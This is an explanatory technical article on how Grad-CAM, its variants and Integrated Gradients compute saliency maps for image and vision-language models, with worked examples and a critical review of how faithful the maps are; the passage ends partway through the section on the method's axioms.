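# Saliency maps from Grad-CAM and Guided Integrated Gradients: how they are computed and how far they can be trusted

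## What a saliency map is and how it is derived from a model

A saliency map is an array of numbers showing how much each part of a machine-learning model's input counted towards a prediction, according to a stated rule. For a photograph, software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap, with the brightest colours on the pixels or regions that scored highest. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, which is research that tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to people. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described one of the earliest rules for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Grad-CAM and Guided Integrated Gradients are later methods that both compute the gradient of a class score. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's internal activations and produces a coarse map of regions. Guided Integrated Gradients adds up gradients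 along a path from a reference image to the real one and produces a map of individual pixels.

### The class score and the layers behind it

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each class. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network that Simonyan and colleagues trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs had 1,000 classes, and so 1,000 outputs. These raw outputs are called class scores, or logits, and F(x) is the score of one chosen class for the input x. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

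Saliency methods usually start from a class's score, because its probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, dog and cat, and both score 2 for an image. The probability of "dog" is then 50 per cent. If the cat score drops to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 88 per cent, although the dog score is unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using scores when they generated images to fit a class, and reported that using probabilities produced less distinct images.

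A network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and adds constants. Many layers then apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, each score would be only a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

In a convolutional network (CNN), the early layers slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map, written A^k for the k-th filter, with high values where the local pattern fits the filter and low values elsewhere. A small network used in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) classifies handwritten digits from grey images 28 pixels on a side. Its first layer turns the image into four feature maps of 13 by 13 cells, and the next layer turns those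 into four maps of 6 by 6. A cell in the top left corner of a 6 by 6 map still responds to the top left of the digit. The network then puts these 144 numbers into a list, and two ordinary layers turn the list into ten scores, one per digit. The list has no spatial layout, so methods that need a rough one, such as Grad-CAM, usually take their numbers from the last convolutional layer.

### The gradient as a map

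Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and computes the score F = 3a − 2b. Raising a by 0.01 raises F by 0.03, and raising b by 0.01 lowers F by 0.02. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, (3, −2). Assigning each rate to its input, 3 to a and −2 to b, gives a saliency map.

When a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the map is the same for every input. A deep network's score is nonlinear, so its gradient describes how the score changes only near the input where it was computed. Simonyan and colleagues justified using the gradient because, close to a given image, a weighted sum with the gradient as its weights approximates the network. The pixels with the largest gradient entries are then the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and the researchers expected these pixels to lie on the object.

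A gradient measures how fast the score changes with an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the score. With a = 0 and b = 5, the score 3a − 2b is −10, and all of it comes from b, but the gradient map still assigns the larger number to a. Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives 0 for a and −10 for b, which is closer to what "contribution" means. Several later methods use this product or a refinement of it.

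### Backpropagation

Changing each input slightly and recording the effect on the output is impractical because networks have so many inputs. Backpropagation computes the rate at which the output changes with every input in one pass from the output back to the input. Developers use the same procedure in training to compute the rate at which the error changes with each weight. For a saliency map, they keep the weights fixed and continue the pass back to the pixels.

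A network with two inner values shows the steps:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a − 2b)
- F = 2·h1 + 5·h2

At the input a = 1, b = 1, the sums inside the two ReLUs are 2 and −1, so h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and F = 4. The backward sweep starts at F, which changes at rate 2 with h1 and at rate 5 with h2. A ReLU passes a rate back unchanged if its input was positive and passes back zero otherwise, so the first ReLU passes back 2 and the second passes back 0. Multiplying the 2 by the first ReLU's weights on a and b gives the gradient (2, 2).

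At a = 3, b = 1, both sums are positive (4 and 1), so both contribute to the gradient. The entry for a is now 2 + 5 = 7, and the entry for b is 2 + 5·(−2) = −8. The model is the same, but its map has changed from (2, 2) to (7, −8), and increasing b now lowers the score instead of raising it. A gradient map describes one model at one input, so a reader cannot apply it to another picture.

For a colour image, the sweep produces three rates per pixel, one for each colour, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the three rates and kept the largest. A pixel with rates of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.7. For a picture 224 pixels on a side, this step reduces 150,528 numbers to 50,176. The map no longer shows which colour each value came from, or whether more of that colour would raise or lower the score. Simonyan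 and colleagues also averaged their published maps over ten cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, so even this simplest method involves choices unrelated to the model.

### A second set of numbers

A classifier outputs only scores. The saliency map comes from a separate calculation that someone chooses and runs afterwards. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, classes saliency maps as mainly post-hoc because they need no change to the model's design or training. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls the model the explanandum, meaning the thing to explain, and the component that produces the explanation the explanator. Either one can be at fault even when the other works well.

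*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one number, the attribution, for each input feature. The paper explains that a single prediction can be divided among many features in infinitely many ways. For example, the score 3a − 2b is 1 at a = 1, b = 1, and the attribution pairs (3, −2), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all add up to 1. Designers limit the options by adding requirements, such as that a feature with no effect on the model must get zero, but Wang and colleagues caution that an explanation that meets such requirements may still not be useful.

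The rule used to compute a saliency map can change which parts of an image a reader thinks the network relied on. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a photograph of a dog sitting by a book, which a standard network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The plain gradient map marks the dog and some of the area around the book. The Grad-CAM map for the same network, picture and class marks only the area of the book.

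### Why the map depends on the kind of input

An attribution map has the same shape as its input, or a coarser one that software can enlarge to match. It assigns a value to each location but doesn't describe what is there, so the reader has to recognise that from the input.

A grid of 14 by 14 values over a photograph 224 pixels on a side has one value for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. If the high values fall on a dog's ear, a viewer can see this and ask whether an ear is a sensible basis for the label. If the same 196 values were attached to 196 unlabelled sensor readings from a factory, the result would be statements such as "reading 87 has the value 0.9", which nobody can use without knowing what reading 87 measures. Neighbouring cells in the photograph also show neighbouring parts of a scene, so a cluster of high values forms a visible patch. The order of the sensor readings may be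 arbitrary, and shuffling them would scatter any such patch without losing information.

Most real inputs fall between the dog and the factory. On a chest X-ray, a layperson can see where the bright patch is but can't tell whether that part of the lung should matter. Even on easy pictures, a bright ear doesn't show whether its shape, colour or texture affected the score. Experiments on how people read maps of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are covered later.

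### Two meanings of "formal"

A saliency map is formal in the sense that an explicit mathematical rule produces it. Once the model, the input and the rule's settings are fixed, the calculation requires no judgement, and anyone who runs it gets the same numbers.

In logic-based explanation, "formal" means that the explanation comes with a proof. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever 3a − 2b is above zero, both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the case to explain is a = 1, b = 1. If a stays at 1, the score is at least 1 whatever b is, so a alone guarantees the answer. If only b stays at 1, the score can fall to −2. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, and from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Here, the set containing only a is an abductive explanation. The gradient map (3, −2) gives b two-thirds of the weight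 of a, but doesn't show that b is free to vary. A prediction can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. In a three-feature example from Boumazouza and colleagues, the first feature alone is enough, and so are the other two together. Such proofs take a lot of computation. For the small digit network described above, the explanations held about 114 of the 784 pixels fixed on average and took 34 seconds each to compute, and the guarantee covered only changes of up to 0.05 in each of the remaining pixels. Saliency maps carry no guarantee of this kind. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) notes that Integrated Gradients, the method on which Guided Integrated Gradients builds, highlights influential features but proves nothing about where the model's decision would flip.

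### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map is faithful if it agrees with what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Maps often have both properties, so the two are easy to confuse.

A saliency map can be faithful to a model and still look wrong to viewers when the model relies on something it should not. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a car classifier whose training photographs mostly show cars on highways. Ordinary training does not stop the network from relying on the road, and the network can score well on similar photographs by doing so. If it does, a faithful map would mark the road, and most viewers would think the map was bad. A map that marked the car would look right to them, even though it would hide the defect. Choosing a saliency method by how sensible its maps look therefore tends to favour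 methods that fail on the models that most need inspection.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the first wave of gradient methods and finds that their developers compared them mostly by eye, with no guarantee that a map matched the model's reasoning. Simonyan and colleagues also measured how well their maps located objects. They took the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map as a sample of the object and the bottom 30 per cent as a sample of the background, extended both by colour, and drew a box around the resulting object region. This procedure had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, against 29.9 per cent for the winning system. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions, and it shows that large gradients tend to fall on objects. But the contest compared the boxes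 with ones people had drawn, so it measured agreement with human annotators. A map that correctly marked the highway as the model's evidence would have lost points.

Measuring faithfulness directly is harder because nobody has the right answer to compare with. A person can check any claim about the model 3a − 2b by reading the whole model, but cannot do this for a network with millions of weights. One common substitute is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the score falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a picture with holes in it differs from anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the holes. A more modest test, introduced in 2018, is to replace the model's weights with random ones and check whether the map changes at all.

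## Grad-CAM: weighting a network's feature maps by their gradients

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) multiplies each feature map of a convolutional network by a weight that reflects how strongly the map affects a class score, then adds up the results. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it from class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer.

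### CAM and the layer it needs

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end in global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature map with the average of its cells. Such a network computes a class score as a weighted sum of these averages:

F = w_1 · mean(A^1) + w_2 · mean(A^2) + …

The weight w_k, learned in training, links feature map k to the class. Weighting the maps before averaging them gives the same score, so the score is also the average of a single grid, w_1·A^1 + w_2·A^2 + …, which Zhou and colleagues called the class activation map. Each cell shows how much one location raised or lowered the score. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

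Many networks of the time did not end this way. AlexNet and VGG, two widely used image classifiers, for example, have several fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the scores. Every output of such a layer depends on every input, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed these layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters followed by average pooling, and trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million photographs. VGG's top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and fell to 44.9 per cent only after the researchers added two more convolutional layers. The map that CAM produces also describes the altered network, which may not work the same way as the original.

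### From trained weights to gradients

In a CAM network with Z cells per feature map, increasing one cell of A^k by a small amount raises that map's average by 1/Z times that amount and changes the score by w_k/Z times that amount. The gradient of the score is therefore w_k/Z at every cell of A^k. So the gradients give the class weights up to the constant factor 1/Z, which disappears when software rescales the saliency map for display.

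Gradients also exist in networks that have no such weights, because backpropagation works through any number of fully connected layers. Selvaraju and colleagues put the gradients in the place of CAM's weights, which removed the need to alter or retrain the network. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network, and keep the class score F and the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer, after their ReLU.
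2. Backpropagate from F to those feature maps and stop there. Each feature map now has a grid of gradients of the same size.
3. Average each grid of gradients over its positions to get one weight per feature map: α_k = mean(∂F/∂A^k).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results: α_1·A^1 + α_2·A^2 + ….
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale its values for display.

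On a CAM network, this gives the CAM map with the negative cells set to zero. In a shorter paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) identify the ReLU as the only difference. Averaging in step 3 loses no information on a CAM network because the gradient is the same at every cell. In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging it can produce a map that marks regions the model did not use, a problem discussed in a later section.

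The method takes little compute, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. F can be any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for whole captions and for the answers a network gave to questions about pictures. When they asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" highlighted its red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

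### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, written row by row:

- A^1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], with a gradient of 0.5 at every cell
- A^2 = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with a gradient of −1 at every cell

Averaging the gradients gives the weights α_1 = 0.5 and α_2 = −1. Multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding the results gives [[2, 0], [0, −2]]. The ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, so the Grad-CAM map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. If this were the map for "cat" in a picture with a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right, the heatmap would show one bright patch on the cat.

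The ReLU removed the −2 at the bottom right, where the pattern that A^2 detects was present and lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the map to show only positive influence, and argued that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error in their object-finding test from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent.

It also means that the map's total no longer reflects the score. A CAM network with class weights of 2 and −4 would produce exactly these gradients, and its score would be 2·1 − 4·0.5 = 0. The cells of the weighted sum also add up to 0, but those of the finished map add up to 2. A viewer would see the evidence for the cat but not that something else in the picture had cancelled it out.

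Rescaling also hides how large a map's values are. Software usually stretches a map so that its largest value becomes 1, which makes a map with a peak of 0.002 look as bright as one with a peak of 2. A bright heatmap therefore doesn't mean that the class scored highly. Grad-CAM even produced clear maps of a cat and a dog in an adversarial image that the network confidently labelled "airliner" (discussed later).

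Grad-CAM can also map the evidence against a class, which the ReLU normally removes. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients before averaging them, and called the result a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, the weighted sum becomes [[−2, 0], [0, 2]], and the map after the ReLU is [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. This map marks the dog as the region that counts against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues state that removing the contents of such regions would make the model more confident in the class. They illustrated this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, but did not measure how often removal has this effect.

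### Why the last convolutional layer

Later layers of a network tend to respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, while early layers respond to edges and textures. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layer to be the best compromise because it is the last layer that preserves the patterns' positions. They compared maps from different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 by eye and found that the earlier the layer, the worse its map located the object.

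Using the last convolutional layer limits the map's detail. In VGG-16, that layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel image. This grid can separate a cat from a dog sitting next to it, but not an eye from the fur around it if both fall in the same square. Each cell also responds to pixels outside its own square, because several layers of filters come before it, so a bright cell shows only approximately where the relevant pixels are.

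Enlarging the grid does not add information. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills in the missing pixels by blending neighbouring cells. This creates the smooth, rounded blobs typical of Grad-CAM heatmaps, and their outlines reflect the blending more than the shapes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suggested that the frames were too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect with CAM. GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose last grid has 7 by 7 cells, classified images more accurately than a shortened version whose last grid has 14 by 14 cells, but was worse at locating objects.

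### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces sharp maps of individual pixels. Ordinary backpropagation blocks a value passing back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the value if the value itself is negative, as Nie and Zhang (2018) explain in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

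In a network with h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a − 2b) and F = 2·h1 − 5·h2, both ReLUs have positive inputs at a = 3, b = 1, so ordinary backpropagation passes back 2 through h1 and −5 through h2. The gradient is 2 − 5 = −3 for a and 2 + 10 = 12 for b. Guided backpropagation replaces the −5 with zero and returns (2, 2), which is not the gradient of F. It ignores h2, which has the stronger effect on the score, and assigns a positive value to a even though raising a lowers the score.

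Guided backpropagation maps look clean and show fine edges, but they depend little on the class. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues could not tell the map for "tiger cat" from the one for "boxer". Nie and Zhang also concluded that the method improves visual quality but weakens the map's ability to mark the pixels that matter for a particular class.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so the dog disappears from the map for "tiger cat" and the cat's stripes and pointed ears remain. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. The map only weakly supports this interpretation, because Grad-CAM contributes just the rough region, while the stripes come from guided backpropagation,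 which would also have drawn them for "boxer".

### How well Grad-CAM finds objects

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localization task, among other tests. In this task, a method must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, and a prediction counts as correct only if both are right. They computed a map for each predicted class, kept the cells above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected patch.

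All the methods in the table explain VGG-16, although CAM needed the altered version. The gradient map is Simonyan and colleagues' method. Contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP) is another method that traces a class score back through the network. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Method | Localization, top-1 | Localization, top-5 | Classification, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
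| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |
| CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM beats CAM by 0.69 points on the top-1 measure, which uses only the highest-scoring class, and loses by 1.27 points on the top-5 measure, which allows five guesses. Its top-1 lead comes from leaving the more accurate classifier unchanged, not from drawing better boxes. Grad-CAM's network classified 69.62 per cent of the images correctly, but the method drew a wrong box for about 38 in every 100 of those (26.13 per cent of all images), compared with about 36 in every 100 for CAM. Keeping the classifier unchanged is a practical advantage, but the resulting lead is weak evidence of the quality of the maps.

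This test also does little to check whether a map is specific to the class it is supposed to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues took the absolute value of every gradient before averaging, so that evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. The top-1 error fell from 59.65 to 58.19 per cent in a simpler version of the test that used one crop per image, although they thought the resulting maps looked slightly worse. They pointed out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object. On such photographs, a map that marks any object will do well, even if it ignores the class.

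The pointing game is better suited to images with several objects. In the original version, each method maps an object known to be in the image and scores a hit if the map's brightest point lies on that object. This doesn't penalize confident maps of absent objects. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore used the network's five highest-scoring classes, some of them wrong, and let each method reject a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and c-MWP 60.30 per cent on a GoogLeNet network further trained on photographs of everyday scenes.

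That result depends on the height of the map's peak, which the usual rescaling removes. Published heatmaps all peak at 1, so a reader could not use one to reject a class in this way. Both tests also measure agreement with human annotators, not faithfulness.

### Comparison with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparison with occlusion maps, which do not depend on human annotators. To make an occlusion map, they covered one square of the image, ran the altered image through the network, and recorded the change in the class score at that position, then repeated this with the square in other positions. A large drop means that the covered area supported the class, and a rise suggests that it contained evidence for something else. Occlusion needs a full forward pass for every position, so it is much slower than Grad-CAM.

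The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each saliency map and the occlusion map. This number is 1 if the regions have the same order of importance in both maps and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs, the average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than all existing methods.

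The ranking supports the narrower claim that Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than the three older methods in the comparison did. But a correlation of 0.254 is still low: one ordering accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so the two maps would disagree about the importance of most regions.

Part of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps themselves, which change with the size of the covering square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35, which balanced sharpness and smoothness. As with deleted pixels, the blank square itself may also cause some of the change in the score. And if the network can recognise an animal from either its head or its body alone, covering one of them changes the score very little, so the occlusion map shows both as unimportant. Because of these problems, a low correlation with occlusion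 maps doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is wrong, though it gives little support for Grad-CAM either.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

Another experiment tested whether the maps could help find a fault in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the same search engine, but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a separate test set. Its Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the person's face and hairstyle, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

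The researchers then found that 78 per cent of the doctors in the training images were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, so a network could classify most of them correctly by gender alone. They added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90 per cent. In the published examples, the maps for the retrained network highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

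This is one of the better arguments for using saliency maps, because the researchers used the map to form a hypothesis about the model, then checked it by counting the training images and retraining. But the experiment does not show that the map was necessary. The list of misclassified people already suggested that gender mattered, and adding the missing groups would probably have improved accuracy even without a map. A comparison with a second team that had only the errors and the training images would have shown how much Grad-CAM added.

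### Later ways of setting the weights

Many later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum but compute the weights differently. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods. Score-CAM does not use gradients. It masks the image with each enlarged feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, which takes a forward pass per feature map. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by the effect of removing it. LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, based on positive gradients, and can therefore extract finer detail from earlier layers. Finer-CAM instead explains why one class scored higher than a similar one.

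Several of these methods address saturation, a weakness of all plain gradients. Suppose a class score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 3, then stays level. If the feature has a value of 4 in some image, its gradient is 0, and Grad-CAM gives it a weight of 0 even though it contributed to the score. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) replaced the single gradient with an average over many altered versions of the image, each blended with a sample from a reference dataset, and kept the rest of the algorithm. They reported better results than existing CAM methods in an evaluation with 19 measures. The whole family is hard to rank, however, because papers measure faithfulness, localization and robustness in different ways, as Eshghi and colleagues found.

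### Vision transformers have no feature maps

Grad-CAM is now also commonly used with vision transformers, an architecture from 2020 that does not use convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image 224 pixels on a side becomes 196 tokens. The standard design adds a class token, which does not belong to any part of the image. All the tokens then go through a series of blocks, each with an attention step that updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, using several sets of weights, called heads, in parallel. After the last block, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

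Applying Grad-CAM to such a model requires choosing what to use as a feature map. One option is to take the k-th number from only the 196 patch tokens and arrange these numbers in the order of the patches, which gives a 14 by 14 grid that can replace A^k. The weight can be the gradient with respect to these numbers, averaged over the patch tokens as in the original method, or the gradient with respect to the class token's k-th number. The weighted sum, the ReLU and the enlargement stay the same.

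Another option is to use the attention weights as feature maps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) did this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* to compare Grad-CAM with their own method. They took the class token's attention weights for each patch in the last attention layer and treated each head as one feature map. A map of attention weights shows which patches the class token attended to, whereas a map of token values shows which patches contain features that affect the score.

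In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed many such maps for a single photograph of a terrier that a standard vision transformer had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. The researchers counted well over 100 plausible maps for one model, depending on which block, which numbers within the block and which gradient were used.

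Using the last layer, which works for convolutional networks, can fail in vision transformers. After the final block, the classifier uses only the class token, so changing the patch tokens there has no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. Wall and colleagues found that maps from the final layer could be almost blank, and that middle layers often gave more plausible ones. A common software library avoids the problem by taking activations and gradients from just before an attention step, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token.

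A further difficulty is that attention can bring information into a token from anywhere in the image, whereas a cell of a convolutional feature map always depends mostly on the area around it. A token at the top left in a late layer may therefore contain information about an object at the bottom right, and the map would mark the wrong place. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) avoids this with a model in which patch tokens never exchange information and the class token only collects contributions from them. The class score is then a sum with one term per patch, and these terms form an exact map of the CAM kind. As with CAM, developers must train a new model and accept some loss of accuracy.

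Few papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers explain which version they used. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied the method or a close relative to these networks, found through an April 2026 search of three large open-access sources. Of these, 101 cited only work on convolutional networks, and 17 cited only the software library. Only 26 justified their version or named earlier work they had followed. In 135 papers, the maps served purely as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a system, for example to choose which patches to hide or to give a segmentation model a starting point. In those papers, an unclear definition affects the system's output as well as its explanation. Wall and colleagues did not test which version is most faithful, but their audit shows that "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough for a reader to reproduce a map from a transformer, and that researchers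 had plenty of room to pick the best-looking map.

### Models that combine images and text

Of the 175 papers, 54 applied Grad-CAM to vision-language models, which process images together with text. Users of these models must choose which output to explain. CLIP computes how well a picture matches a sentence, so the similarity score replaces the class score and the map changes with the wording. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports that methods based on CLIP's attention weights gave unsatisfactory maps, possibly because those weights are concentrated on few patches. For its feature maps, it instead uses the values that the attention step combines. It gives each map a weight based on gradients and each position a separate weight.

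Other models have cross-attention layers, where each word of the text takes information from the image patches. The layer's outputs correspond to words, so they can't be arranged into an image. Instead, the attention weights from one word to all patches can serve as feature maps, giving a separate map for each word. Wall and colleagues tried this on BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption fits an image, and found that the map changed considerably with the choice of word and layer.

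One backward pass is enough to explain a classifier's single answer, but a chatbot that describes a photograph generates a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own score. *DEX-AR* (2026) computes the gradient of each generated token's score with respect to the image tokens inside the model, adds up the gradients for each image token, and then combines the results for the whole answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025) also needs one backward pass per generated token, so explaining a 100-token answer takes 100 passes. It gives more weight to tokens that relate closely to the image and the question, since a word such as "the" depends little on the picture.

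Adding maps this way assumes that each one reflects only its own token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* that every generated token also depends on the text before it. If a model has just written "a dog on a", its map for the next word may still highlight the dog, because the word "dog" is part of the input. Their method estimates this interference from earlier tokens and reduces it before drawing the map.

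## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients between a baseline and the input

Integrated Gradients compares an input with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference between their class scores among the input's features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), partly because a plain gradient can miss a feature whose effect on the score has levelled off. The method needs only gradients with respect to the input, so it also works on models without convolutional layers, such as those that classify text or molecules.

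### Saturation

Saturation can reduce gradients with respect to the input to 0, just as it can reduce a Grad-CAM weight to 0. Suppose a model has one input and computes F(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x an attribution of 0, and multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0. But increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

Image classifiers saturate too. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how fast a network's output changed as they brightened a photograph from black to its normal intensity. After about 30 per cent of the way, the output barely changed.

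Integrated Gradients also uses the gradients from before the score levelled off. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the gradient of min(x, 1) is 1 until x reaches 1 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the total rise in the score.

### The formula and its approximation

With many features, the method moves all of them together along a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. At position t, the model receives x' + t·(x − x'). If the baseline is black, this is the photograph at a fraction t of its normal brightness. The attribution of feature i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

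IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + t·(x − x'))/∂x_i dt

Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x' + (k/m)·(x − x'))/∂x_i

For min(x, 1), five steps put x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Each step requires a backward pass, so a map made with 100 steps takes about 100 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

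### Completeness

Integrated Gradients is complete, which means that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'). To prove this, let g(t) be the score at position t on the line. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

g'(t) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F(x' + t·(x − x'))/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x').

The proof of completeness requires the gradient to exist along almost all of the line. The 2017 paper assumed only that F is differentiable almost everywhere, and *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) points out that completeness needs stronger conditions. For example, max(a, b) has no gradient where a = b, which is the case at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

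Users can check the approximation against completeness. In the five-step example, the attributions total 0.8 but the true difference is 1, so the calculation needs more steps. Completeness also lets users add attributions together. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3 per cent. But many different ways of dividing the total would satisfy completeness.

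### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing properties, or axioms, that it should have. They had looked for an experiment to rank attribution methods, but none they could think of separated faults in the method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the image.

Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. If the model's output never depends on a feature, its attribution must be zero. Plain gradients fail the first part, as min(x, 1) shows. A complete method always passes the first part, because the only feature that differs must account for the whole difference in score.

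Implementation invariance requires that two networks have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because the gradients of the output with respect to the input depend only on the function the network computes. Grad-CAM does not always meet it, because it uses inner feature maps, which can differ between two such networks.

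Linearity concerns a model that is a weighted sum of two others: its map must be the same weighted sum of their maps.

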